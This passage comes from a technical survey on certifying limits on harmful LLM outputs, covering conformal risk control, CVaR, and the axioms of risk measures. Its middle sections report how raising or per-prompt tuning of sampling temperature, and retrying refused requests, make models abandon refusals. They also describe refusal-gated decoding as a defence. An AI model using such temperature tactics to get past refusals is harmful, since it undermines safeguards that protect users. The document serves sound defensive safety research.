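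The rule limits the mean loss, which is the violation rate if each returned answer that scores above τ has a loss of 1 and every other outcome has a loss of 0. The term B/(n + 1) sets the lowest limit a developer can certify, so a limit of one in a million takes at least 999,999 examples, all clean. That is a third of the earlier number because the guarantee is weaker. It averages over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a filter that breaks the limit as long as the average stays within it. In one of the paper's tests, on finding growths in medical images, the target was 0.1 and the measured risk averaged 0.0987 over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. The measured risk must have been above the target in nearly half of the splits, although some of that variation comes from the limited test data.

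The guarantee fails if tightening the filter can increase the loss, as it might when the system replaces a rejected answer instead of refusing. The expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to such cases if the procedure is stable, which roughly means that adding one example changes the result little. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) improves any valid procedure of the original kind, but the improved procedure still bounds an expected loss and assumes exchangeability.

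*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) uses calibration data to test, for each possible cutoff, the hypothesis that the mean loss is above μ. It keeps only the cutoffs for which the test rejects that hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, every cutoff it keeps has a mean loss of at most μ, so the guarantee covers whichever one the developer chooses. The calibration examples must be independent draws from one distribution, but the loss may rise or fall as the filter tightens.

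Testing many cutoffs makes a false pass more likely. One correction is to divide δ by the number of cutoffs. With 100 cutoffs and δ = 5%, this raises the number of clean samples needed for a one-in-a-million limit from 3 million to 7.6 million. Testing from the strictest cutoff to the loosest and stopping at the first failure avoids the need for extra samples. For losses with no maximum, the method provides only a normal approximation. As with high-confidence RLHF, this approximation is least reliable when rare disasters dominate the mean.

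### Several filters, and limits on CVaR

Services often have more than one filter. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ranks the filters by priority, and the first one an answer fails determines the response, such as a refusal or a warning. Its algorithm sets the cutoffs one after another. If the data are exchangeable, the expected loss from each response stays within a chosen limit and falls short of it by at most an amount of order 1/n. In a test on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgements, the algorithm kept three such losses close to their targets.

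The budgets can limit things other than harm. In the paper's two-filter example, the first budget caps how often the system refuses to answer. The algorithm makes the cost of the answers that pass as low as it can within these budgets, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level for that cost. A developer who wants a certified ceiling on harm has to include harm in the costs that the budgets limit.

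The same tools can certify CVaR, because the loss in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, η + (H − η)₊/α, can't rise when the filter tightens. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) generalises conformal risk control to limit CVaR directly, under the same assumptions of exchangeability and a loss that never rises as the filter tightens. The loss can now be as large as B/α, so smaller tails need more data. Certifying a CVaR of 10 on a scale of 0 to 100 takes about 1,000 clean examples at α = 1% and a million at α = 0.001%.

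*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* gives a bound with confidence 1 − δ for CVaR, value at risk or any other weighted average of quantiles. For each calibration prompt, the method samples several answers, keeps those that a machine scorer rates below a cutoff, and records the worst human rating among them. It then loosens the cutoff as long as an upper bound on the CVaR of these ratings stays within a chosen limit. At deployment, the system can return any answer that the scorer rates below the final cutoff. The prompts must be independent draws from one distribution.

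The paper compares three upper bounds. The tightest adds a multiple of the standard error to the estimated CVaR, but it is only approximately valid in finite samples. The other two hold for any sample size. One uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which puts a band of equal width around the entire distribution. With the 6,000 calibration prompts in the paper's experiment and δ = 5%, the band extends 1.75 percentage points on each side. At α = 10%, the bound therefore assigns the maximum score to the worst 17.5% of the tail. At α = 1%, it assigns the maximum score to the whole tail, which makes it useless.

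In that experiment, all three versions kept the toxicity of a Llama 2 model's answers within the limits, and the approximate version needed to sample the fewest answers. But the smallest tail tested was 10%, the "human" ratings came from a toxicity classifier, and the "machine" scorer was a deliberately degraded copy of that classifier. The experiment supports the procedure for broad tails but didn't test its approximate bound when a sample contains only a handful of tail outputs.

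| Method | What it bounds | Guarantee | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Mean or violation rate | On average over calibration sets | Exchangeable |
| *Learn then Test* | Mean or violation rate | With confidence 1 − δ | Independent |
| *MultiRisk* | Mean cost of each filter's response | On average over calibration sets | Exchangeable |
| *Conformal Risk Training* | CVaR | Over calibration set and next case together | Exchangeable |
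| Conformal tail risk control | CVaR, value at risk or other averages of quantiles | With confidence 1 − δ, approximate in the tightest version | Independent |

All of these certificates apply to the decoding settings that produced the calibration data, including the temperature.

### When a certificate is out of reach

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, asks when any such procedure can succeed. Suppose the unfiltered model has a mean loss of m, and the developer wants a mean of at most μ among the answers that the filter lets through. If M is the largest possible loss, the system must withhold at least a share

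(m − μ)/(M − μ)

of its answers. The reason is that the released answers can account for a mean of at most μ, and each withheld answer for at most M. A model that gets 42% of its answers wrong must withhold at least 35.6% of them to reach an error rate of 10%, however good the filter is.

For rare harm, this minimum is small. Going from one harmful answer in a thousand to one in a million requires withholding only about 0.1% of answers, provided the filter picks out exactly the harmful ones. The difficulty is in building such a filter and collecting enough data to prove that it works.

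That amount depends heavily on which statistical bound is used. Kotte compares three bounds, and the table applies them to a sample with no violations, a limit of one in a million and δ = 5%.

| Bound | Clean samples needed |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation for yes/no outcomes | 3 million |
| Betting bound | 6 million |
| Empirical Bernstein bound | 8.6 million |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 1.8 trillion |

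Hoeffding's inequality, which can be used in high-confidence RLHF for bounded scores, doesn't account for how little the scores vary, whereas the Bernstein bound uses their variance. The betting bound is based on an imaginary gambler who bets on each example that the loss will be below the limit. The limit is certified once the gambler's money has grown by a factor of 1/δ. In Kotte's experiments on tasks such as extracting names and answering factual questions, the differences between the bounds were smaller because the targets were 5% or more. Of 716 combinations of model, dataset, scorer and target, Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 at the stricter targets, the Bernstein bound 72 and the betting bound 80.

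Kotte also calibrated filters on one dataset and used them on another where the unfiltered model's error rate was above the target. The filters broke the limit in 14 of 16 cases, and adjusting the cutoff during use didn't fix this at any of the seven adjustment speeds tested. A monitor that kept retesting the limit correctly certified none of the 16. But the monitor needs the true loss of each answer, which for harmful outputs would mean reviewing the deployed service's traffic as well as a calibration set.

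## How sampling temperature changes the guarantees

The decoding temperature, T, controls how randomly a model picks each token. Developers raise it to make text more varied and lower it to make text more predictable, and many services let users choose it. Changing T changes the distribution of harm scores even if the model and the prompts stay the same.

If pᵢ is the model's own probability for token i, sampling at temperature T picks that token with probability

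pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. Raising T brings them closer together, until every token is equally likely, and lowering T moves them apart, until the most probable token has all the probability, which is greedy decoding. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising T always makes the choice of the next token more uncertain but never changes which token is most likely.

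### Heating and cooling a refusal

Suppose the first token of an answer to a harmful request determines whether the model refuses or complies, and at T = 1 it refuses with probability 99.9%, or odds of 999 to 1. Sampling at temperature T raises these odds to the power 1/T. At T = 2 the odds of refusal fall to the square root of 999, about 32 to 1, so the model complies 3.1% of the time, while at T = 0.5 they rise to about a million to one.

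Raising the sampling temperature multiplies the probability of the rarest failures the most. A failure with a probability of one in a thousand at T = 1 becomes about 31 times as common at T = 2, while one with a probability of one in a million becomes 1,000 times as common. Even T = 1.2 raises a probability of one in a million to about one in 100,000. Three million samples without a failure at T = 1 therefore provide very little evidence about the failure rate at T = 2.

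Lowering the temperature makes harm more likely when the harmful continuation is the more likely one. If the model complies with a harmful request 60% of the time at T = 1, it complies 69% of the time at T = 0.5 and always under greedy decoding. Raising the temperature moves the probability of compliance towards 50% but not below it, because the harmful continuation remains the more likely one.

Real traffic contains both weak and well-defended prompts. If 1% of prompts draw a harmful answer 60% of the time and the other 99% draw one 0.1% of the time, the overall violation rate is 0.70% at T = 1. The rate rises to 3.6% at T = 2, because the well-defended prompts fail more often, and to 1% under greedy decoding, because the weak prompts always fail. The model would therefore meet a limit of 0.8% at T = 1 but exceed it at T = 2 and under greedy decoding.

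### What temperature does to a trained limit

As described earlier, the best model under a limit on average harm, π*, reweights the reference model π₀ by exp((r − λH)/β), with λ as the price of harm and β as the price of moving away from π₀. Raising the probability of each complete answer to the power 1/T and renormalising gives

π_T(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1/T) · exp((r − λH)/(βT)).

Sampling at a temperature T above 1 thus flattens the reference model's distribution and divides the safety term by T. Suppose the odds of a refusal over a harmful answer are 99 to 1 under the reference model, and training improves them by a factor of about 10, to 999 to 1. At T = 2, the reference odds shrink to about 10 to 1 and the training factor to about 3.2, and multiplying them gives the 32 to 1 above.

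Doubling λ would restore the safety term at T = 2 but not the reference model's tendency to refuse. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) gives a formula for finding the right multiplier λ before training, but the result depends on the reference model, so a flatter reference model generally needs a different λ.

Methods that apply the safety term during generation avoid half of this problem. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) studies distributions with separate settings for the reference model's temperature and the weight on the reward. If a developer samples candidates at a high temperature and selects among them by r − λH, as in the LARA method from Chittepu and colleagues, the safety term keeps its full strength. However, the candidates still come from a flatter distribution, so the developer must recalibrate λ at each temperature.

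The slope of the mean shows which way harm moves. For a single prompt,

dE[H]/d(1/T) = Cov(H, log π*),

where the covariance is taken at temperature T. Heating raises average harm if the more harmful answers tend to be the less probable ones, and lowers it if they tend to be the more probable ones. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, derive a similar rule for the reward that a model gains from cooling. When a limit on the mean binds, a small change of temperature in one direction or the other will break it unless the average covariance happens to be zero.

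For CVaR, (H − η)₊/α replaces H in the covariance. When α = 1%, dividing by α multiplies the effect of any change in the tail by 100.

### Why the formula is only approximate

In practice, models apply temperature to one token at a time, which Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call "myopic". Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that this differs from applying temperature to complete answers and give a two-token example. With its probabilities rescaled to add up to one, the example also works for refusals. Suppose the first token decides whether the model complies and the second decides the wording. The model has one way to refuse, with probability 44.4%, and two ways to comply, with probability 27.8% each. The table shows how often it complies.

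| Method | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token | 61.0% | 55.6% | 52.8% |
| Complete answers | 43.9% | 55.6% | 61.3% |

Lowering the temperature token by token makes compliance more likely, because the likelier first token begins a compliant answer. Lowering it over complete answers instead makes the refusal more likely, because the refusal is the most likely single answer.

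Tomihari and Sato give the exact size of the gap between the two methods. For two possible next tokens a and b, the odds of a against b under complete-answer tempering equal the token-by-token odds multiplied by

exp((1 − 1/T) · (R_a − R_b)).

R_a is the Rényi entropy, of order 1/T, of the text that could follow a. It measures how varied that text is and equals log N for N equally likely continuations. The paper's result is for cooling, but the same algebra covers heating. If compliance can take a million equally likely forms and refusal only one, the formula for complete answers overstates the odds of complying by a factor of 1,000 at T = 2 and understates them by a factor of a million at T = 0.5.

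Refusals tend to be uniform. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that 87 of the 91 refusals Qwen2.5-7B gave to one set of harmful prompts under greedy decoding began with "I'm sorry, but I". For models with such uniform refusals, the formula probably exaggerates both the danger of raising the temperature and the protection from lowering it.

Karan and Du apply temperature to complete answers, using the same kind of repeated rewriting as Dorman and colleagues. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that such samplers miss their target distribution with realistic amounts of computing. Developers therefore can't make the formula exact just by switching samplers, and have to measure harm under the token-by-token method they use.

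### The three limits at different temperatures

In a simple example, a prompt has three possible answers, and a single token decides among them. At T = 1, the model gives a rude answer (harm score 10) with probability 50%, a harmless one (score 0) with probability 49.99%, and a dangerous one (score 100) with probability 0.01%.

| T | Mean | Share above 50 | CVaR of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
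| 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.000002% | 10.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.01% | 10.9 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 0.70% | 73.2 |

Between T = 1 and T = 2, the mean rises by 13%, while the violation rate rises 70-fold and CVaR nearly sevenfold. A limit of 6 on the mean would hold at every temperature in the table except zero, where the model always gives the rude answer because that answer is slightly more likely than any other. A limit of 15 on CVaR would fail only at T = 2, as would a limit of 0.1% on the violation rate.

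At T = 0, each prompt has only one output, so the mean and CVaR of its harm are equal. Limiting the average of the per-prompt CVaRs is therefore the same as limiting mean harm, whatever the tail fraction. CVaR pooled across prompts still differs from the mean, because which prompt arrives is still random and some prompts produce worse outputs than others.

### What happens to refusals in practice

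Howard and colleagues ran the largest of three recent experiments. They tested seven open models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on 2,650 prompts from three safety benchmarks. A model should refuse about half of these prompts. For each prompt they generated one greedy answer and ten samples at each of three temperatures. Three guard models voted on whether each answer was a refusal.

For prompts refused under greedy decoding, an average of 91.9% of samples at T = 2 also refused. The table instead gives the share of these prompts for which at least one of ten samples was a coherent answer rather than a refusal.

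| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

Raising the sampling temperature from T = 1 to T = 2 increased Llama's figure fivefold and Qwen2.5's by less than 50%, so a correction measured on one model can't be applied to another. Llama had the lowest figure at T = 1 but not at T = 2.

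The rate per sample rose much less. On harmful prompts that Qwen2.5 refused under greedy decoding, coherent non-refusals rose from 4.3% of samples at T = 1 to 6.2% at T = 2. If every prompt had a 6.2% chance of a non-refusal on each try, about 47% of prompts would have produced at least one in ten tries. Only 25% did, which suggests that a minority of prompts account for most of the failures. Raising the temperature changed the wording of responses far more than how often the model refused. Stock refusal phrases opened 72.5% of samples at T = 1 and 47.3% at T = 2, but most of the other samples were still refusals.

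Raising the temperature also turned some answers into refusals. At T = 2, Llama no longer refused about 8% of the prompts it had refused under greedy decoding, yet its refusal rate on prompts it should refuse fell only from 78.5% to 76.0%. Reporting only the overall rate would hide most of these changes.

These figures measure refusals, which are only loosely related to harm. Some of the refused prompts were harmless, such as questions that only sound dangerous, and answering those is an improvement. The 91.9% figure also counts incoherent text as a lost refusal. Among prompts that the models had answered harmlessly without refusing, 0.7% to 1.4% of samples at T = 2 were harmful. Howard and colleagues call this risk low. These rates would still exceed a limit of one in a thousand, although judging errors could account for part of them.

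Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, had four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answer 876 harmful prompts at temperatures of T = 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five random seeds at each. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The share of prompts whose label changed between seeds rose from an average of 7.8% at T = 0 to 19.4% at T = 1.

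A changed label is not necessarily a violation, since many changes were between refusal and partial compliance. In a separate analysis of Llama 3.1 8B with another judge, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable category, which means much of the instability involved a mild harm. Full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests this may be because answers are less coherent at higher temperatures. Another possible explanation is that prompts that usually produce a harmful answer do so less reliably as the temperature rises.

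Some of the changes at T = 0 probably reflect the imperfect reproducibility that *SafeStart* also found. Llama produced identical text with all five seeds for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6%. The judge added noise by sometimes giving different labels to identical answers. With only five seeds, the study can't measure the rare failures that temperature should affect most.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) drew 100 samples per prompt at each temperature from a small Gemma model. The failure rate rose from 5.5% at T = 0 to 6.8% at T = 0.7 and 7.6% at T = 1. "Failure" included incoherent and inconsistent answers as well as harmful ones, so harmful answers may not have become more common. A second stage compared four models, with 100 samples per prompt at T = 0 but only 20 at T = 0.8, and the paper reports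 few results by temperature for this stage.

The paper also reports that the estimated failure rate starts near zero and grows with the number of samples. If samples are independent, taking more of them should raise the chance of seeing at least one failure but not the expected rate, so this result needs another explanation before anyone relies on it.

### When heat destroys the answer

Very high temperatures can reduce real harm by making text useless. With Llama's default settings, Howard and colleagues' detector flagged 70.5% of answers as incoherent at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2. A model producing such incoherent text has stopped refusing but can hardly explain how to build a weapon. Counting every non-refusal as harmful would show an almost total failure, while scoring answers on how specific and convincing they are would show very little harm.

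This protection disappears once a developer fixes the incoherence. The usual fix is truncated sampling, which removes unlikely tokens before each choice. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach p. Howard and colleagues used some form of truncation for every model, so their results describe readable text sampled at high temperatures.

Truncation can also remove the harmful option. In the example with a 99.9% chance of refusal, applying the temperature and then top-p sampling with p = 0.95 excludes complying at T = 2, because refusal alone has a probability of 96.9%. At T = 3 the probability of refusal falls to 90.9%, and complying is possible again, at 9.1%. Keeping the 20 most probable tokens would not exclude complying at any temperature, because complying is the second most probable option. Truncation is mainly a way to keep text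 coherent, and any protection it gives depends on the exact settings.

### Choosing, testing and restricting the temperature

The simplest remedy is to fix one temperature and certify the model at that temperature. This has no drawback if users don't need variety, but a developer who releases a model's weights can't enforce it. Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical uses, although Larsen's own compliance figures were not lowest at low temperatures. Lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent, but it also makes a weak prompt fail more consistently.

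A service that permits a range of temperatures needs to meet its limit at the worst one, which isn't always the highest. In the example with 1% weak prompts, the worst temperature between 0 and 1 is 0. Testing several temperatures takes more data and still leaves the ones in between untested. Certifying a violation rate of at most one in a million at five temperatures, with 95% confidence in all five results together, takes 4.6 million clean samples at each, or 23 million in total.

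Users who can set the temperature can choose a different one for each prompt. In the same example, a user who sent the weak prompts at T = 0 and all the others at T = 2 would get harmful answers 4.0% of the time, more than at any single temperature in that range. A limit meant to withstand such users must hold when each prompt is sampled at its own worst temperature.

Howard and colleagues propose refusal-gated decoding, which separates the decision to refuse from the temperature. The system first generates a few tokens greedily and compares them with a list of known refusal openings. If the text no longer matches any opening on the list, the system discards it and samples a new answer at the chosen temperature. Otherwise, it completes the refusal greedily and returns it.

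At T = 2, the gate raised the share of greedy refusals preserved from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused prompts with a coherent non-refusal in ten tries fell from 14.5–38.2% to 1.5–11.9%. For prompts the model doesn't refuse, the typical delay was only 2–4%. Most of the refusals the gate missed opened with a deflection, an objection or a wording that wasn't on the list.

The gate is most valuable against users who retry a refused request. If it recognised every request that the model refuses under greedy decoding, each retry would return the same refusal. This could prevent many of the failures that Angell and colleagues found by sampling each request 10,000 times.

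The gate offers no protection when the greedy answer is harmful, or when that answer isn't a refusal but a later sample might be harmful. It also preserves mistaken refusals, so the share of harmless prompts that models answered was 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points lower with the gate than with ordinary sampling at T = 2. The 98.3% figure is a measured average, so a developer who needs a limit of one in a million would still have to certify the gated system at each temperature it allows.

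## What the axioms of risk measurement favour

Another way to choose among the three limits is to list the properties that any sensible measure of risk should have and check which measures have them. Financial mathematicians have worked this way since the late 1990s, and the theoretical case for CVaR rests largely on their results. They define a **risk measure** ρ as a rule that assigns one number to a random loss. The mean and CVaR are both risk measures. The chance constraint is a limit on a third, value at risk (VaR), because P(H > τ) ≤ α holds exactly when VaR_α(H) ≤ τ.

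### Four axioms for a reserve of money

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four axioms and called a measure that satisfies all of them **coherent**. The axioms make most sense if ρ(H) is an amount of money. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) defines ρ(H) as the capital a bank must add to a position before a supervisor will accept it. Let H and H′ be the losses on two positions in the same scenario, so that H + H′ is the loss from holding both.

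- **Monotonicity:** if H ≤ H′ in every scenario, then ρ(H) ≤ ρ(H′). A position that never loses more than another one shouldn't need more capital.
- **Translation invariance:** ρ(H + c) = ρ(H) + c for any constant c. A certain extra loss of c needs exactly c more capital. Subtracting ρ(H) from the loss therefore leaves a risk of zero.
- **Positive homogeneity:** ρ(βH) = βρ(H) for any β ≥ 0. Counting in cents instead of euros should change the figure but not the requirement.
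- **Subadditivity:** ρ(H + H′) ≤ ρ(H) + ρ(H′). Losses on one position may coincide with gains on the other, so holding both shouldn't need more capital than holding each separately. If a measure broke this rule, a bank could lower its requirement by splitting itself into subsidiaries.

The mean satisfies all four, and satisfies subadditivity with equality. VaR satisfies the first three.

### Why value at risk fails

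If two independent harms each have a 0.9% chance of scoring 100 and otherwise score 0, each has a VaR of 0 at α = 1%, because it exceeds 0 less than 1% of the time. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.991², or 1.79%, which is more than 1%. The VaR of their sum is therefore 100, although their separate VaRs add up to 0. With a hundred such harms, each still has a VaR of 0, but their total has a VaR of 400.

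Whether VaR is subadditive depends on the shape of the losses. Föllmer and Weber point out that it is subadditive when losses are jointly normal and α is at most 50%, because VaR is then the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. The failure arises with losses like those in the example, which are usually zero and occasionally large.

Each harm in the example has a CVaR of 90. In the worst 1% of cases for the sum, both harms occur in 0.0081% of all cases and exactly one occurs in the rest, so the CVaR of the sum is about 101. That is well below 180. The survey *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) credits Acerbi and Tasche with the general proof that CVaR is coherent, and the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives a short route to subadditivity. Let η and η′ be the thresholds that minimise the formula for H and H′. In every scenario,

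(H + H′ − η − η′)₊ ≤ (H − η)₊ + (H′ − η′)₊,

because an excess on one side can cancel a shortfall on the other only after the two are added. With the threshold η + η′, the formula for the sum is therefore at most CVaR_α(H) + CVaR_α(H′). Choosing the best threshold can only lower it.

The four axioms thus count against VaR, but they don't favour CVaR over the mean or the worst possible score, since all three are coherent.

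### A worst case over other distributions

Every coherent measure has a second form. When there are finitely many outcomes, a measure is coherent exactly when it can be written as

ρ(H) = max E_Q[H],

where Q ranges over some closed, convex set of probability distributions. An imagined adversary picks the distribution in the set with the highest mean loss. For the mean, the set contains only the original distribution P. For the worst possible score, it contains every distribution. This form also explains subadditivity: for the sum of two losses the adversary must pick one Q that serves for both, whereas for separate losses it can pick the worst Q for each.

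For CVaR, the set contains every Q that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as it was under P. At α = 1%, the adversary can multiply probabilities by up to 100. Model D from the earlier table scores 100 on 0.9% of its outputs, so the adversary can raise their share to 90%. The other 10% must go to outputs that score 0, so the mean becomes 90, which is D's CVaR.

This gives developers a way to choose α. If CVaR at α = 1% is at most 10, average harm stays at or below 10 under any new mix of prompts in which no prompt is more than 100 times as common as in the original mix. A developer who expects no prompt to become more than 20 times as common could use α = 5%. The guarantee doesn't cover prompts that were absent from the original mix, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

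Föllmer and Weber doubt one of the four axioms. Under positive homogeneity, a position with a risk of zero or less stays acceptable when a bank makes it a thousand times as large, which they call questionable. Heath in 2000, and two pairs of researchers in 2002 (Föllmer and Schied, and Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin), independently replaced positive homogeneity and subadditivity with convexity:

ρ(λH + (1 − λ)H′) ≤ λρ(H) + (1 − λ)ρ(H′) for λ between 0 and 1.

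Under a convex risk measure, splitting money between two positions is no riskier than the average of the two, but risk can grow faster than the size of a position. Entropic risk is convex but not coherent. With k = 0.1, a 0.9% chance of losing 100 has an entropic risk of 52.9, and doubling the loss to 200 raises the risk to 152.9.

Convex measures have a similar second form, under mild technical conditions:

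ρ(H) = sup {E_Q[H] − penalty(Q)}.

The adversary may now use any distribution but pays more for implausible ones. For a coherent measure, the penalty is either zero or infinite.

### Axioms that narrow the choice

Many measures are coherent, so theorists have added further axioms. One is **law invariance**: ρ depends only on the distribution of the loss, and not on which scenarios produce it. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) gives a practical reason for this axiom, which is that observed losses are then enough to estimate the risk. Kusuoka proved in 2001 what coherent measures with this property look like. For bounded losses, on a probability space that allows continuous random variables, a coherent measure is law-invariant exactly when

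ρ(H) = sup ∫ CVaR_λ(H) μ(dλ),

where the supremum is over some set of probability distributions μ on tail fractions λ between 0 and 1. CVaRs are therefore the building blocks of every such measure.

Another axiom, **comonotonic additivity**, removes the supremum. Two losses H and H′ are **comonotonic** if no scenario is worse than another for one loss and better for the other. Such losses can't hedge each other, and the axiom requires that ρ(H + H′) = ρ(H) + ρ(H′). A coherent, law-invariant measure that satisfies this axiom is a single weighted average of CVaRs, with the worst possible score counting as CVaR₀. These are the spectral risk measures that Acerbi introduced, and they all satisfy all six axioms.

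Each CVaR_λ gives weight 1/λ to every quantile in the worst share λ and no weight to the rest. Any weighted average of CVaRs therefore never gives a worse quantile less weight than a better one. For example, half the mean plus half the CVaR of the worst 1% gives a weight of 50.5 to each quantile in the worst 1% and 0.5 to the others. VaR fails this condition because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on the worse ones.

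A spectral measure that puts weight n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ on the quantile VaR_p equals the expected score of the worst of n independent outputs, which makes it easy to interpret for models that people sample repeatedly. Among the weightings that Chittepu and colleagues tested in RAD, the linear weighting corresponds to the worst of two outputs and the power weighting to the worst of three.

Wang and Zitikis (2020), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall*, found axioms that leave only CVaR. They start from the idea of a tail event: an event A, with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, on which a loss takes its largest values. They use four axioms:

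- monotonicity
- law invariance
- prudence, which means that if a sequence of losses converges to H in every scenario and their risks converge too, the limit of those risks is at least ρ(H)
- no reward for concentration, which means that there is an event A such that ρ(H + H′) = ρ(H) + ρ(H′) whenever H and H′ both have A as a tail event

Their theorem covers all losses with a finite mean and fixes the scale by setting ρ(1) = 1. A measure satisfies the four axioms if and only if it is CVaR_α for some α strictly between 0 and 1, and α is then the probability of A. The theorem assumes neither subadditivity nor positive homogeneity, but CVaR_α has both.

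The fourth axiom matters most. If two positions both make their largest losses in the financial crisis a regulator has in mind, the axiom forbids any discount for holding them together, even if they offset each other at all other times. Wang and Zitikis found such a case in 2009, when the largest daily losses of the S&P 500, the NASDAQ and the Dow Jones fell on the same six of 252 trading days.

VaR breaks the axiom. Suppose a crisis has a probability of 1%, and two harms both score 100 in it. Otherwise, the first is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100, and the second scores 100 minus the first one's score. Each harm has a VaR of 100 at α = 1%. Their sum is 200 in the crisis and always 100 outside it, so the VaR of the sum is only 100. The CVaR of the sum is 200, which equals the sum of the two CVaRs.

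The mean satisfies three of the four axioms but breaks prudence. Suppose a model scores −k on one output in k and 0 on the rest. As k grows, negative scores become so rare that the score in any given scenario eventually settles at 0, but the mean stays at −1. This is an extreme form of the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues criticise. If scores can't be negative, the mean satisfies all four axioms.

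Wang and Zitikis say that whether CVaR is the best measure depends on whether one wants the fourth axiom. In *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) call that axiom "arguably quite strong", because it requires the risks of concentrated positions to add up exactly. They replace it with concentration aversion, which requires the sum of two losses with fixed distributions to be at least as risky when the losses share the tail event A as when they don't. The measures with this property are functions of CVaR and the mean. Adding monotonicity, translation invariance and a form of prudence again leaves only CVaR. Their proof covers bounded losses.

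### Ranking forecasts

The statistical arguments mostly favour VaR. Suppose two testers each forecast a risk figure for a model and then observe its outputs. A scoring rule S(x, H) penalises the forecast x when the outcome is H, and the tester with the lower average penalty wins. The comparison is fair only if the true figure has the lowest expected penalty. A risk measure is **elicitable** if some scoring rule always gives the true figure a lower expected penalty than any other forecast. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), Gneiting argued that comparisons of forecasts mean little without such a rule.

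The mean is elicitable through the squared error, (H − x)². VaR is elicitable, apart from ties when a range of values all qualify as the quantile, through

S(x, H) = αx + (H − x)₊.

This is the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression multiplied by α, with the forecast x as the threshold η. Its average is therefore lowest when x is the VaR, and CVaR is that lowest average divided by α.

No scoring rule elicits CVaR alone. The proof uses an observation that Osband made in 1985, which we can illustrate with the two models that showed earlier why CVaR limits are hard to optimise. Each model has a CVaR of 50 at α = 1%, but their combined outputs have a CVaR of 62.5 when each handles half of the requests. If a rule elicited CVaR, a forecast of 50 would have the lowest expected penalty for each model. A forecast's expected penalty on the combined outputs is the average of its expected penalties for the two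 models, so 50 would also have the lowest expected penalty there, even though the true CVaR is 62.5.

(CVaR is nevertheless convex. Convexity concerns averaging two losses within each scenario, whereas dividing requests between two models averages their distributions.)

The problem disappears if each tester forecasts VaR and CVaR together. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that the pair is elicitable under mild conditions. For positive CVaRs, one suitable rule for a forecast v of VaR and c of CVaR is

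log c + [v + (H − v)₊/α]/c.

For any c, the average of the bracket is lowest when v is the VaR, where it equals the CVaR. The remaining expression, log c + CVaR/c, is lowest when c is the CVaR. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) describes the same kind of solution for the variance, which forecasters can report together with the mean.

Requiring a single number to be elicitable rules out nearly every measure. Föllmer and Weber report that, under regularity conditions on the scoring rule, a coherent and elicitable measure must be an **expectile**. This is the value e for which

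a · E[(H − e)₊] = E[(e − H)₊], with a ≥ 1,

so that amounts above e count a times as much as amounts below it. With a = 99, model B, which scores 100 on 1% of its outputs, has an expectile of 50, and the merely rude model A has one of 9.2. If the measure must also be comonotonically additive, only the mean is left. Kou and Peng (2016), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, gave up convexity instead. They considered weighted averages of quantiles whose weights need not favour the worst ones, and found that only VaR and the mean are elicitable.

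| Measure | Coherent | Convex | Comonotonically additive | Elicitable alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| VaR | no | no | yes | yes |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Expectile, a > 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Entropic risk | no | yes | no | yes |

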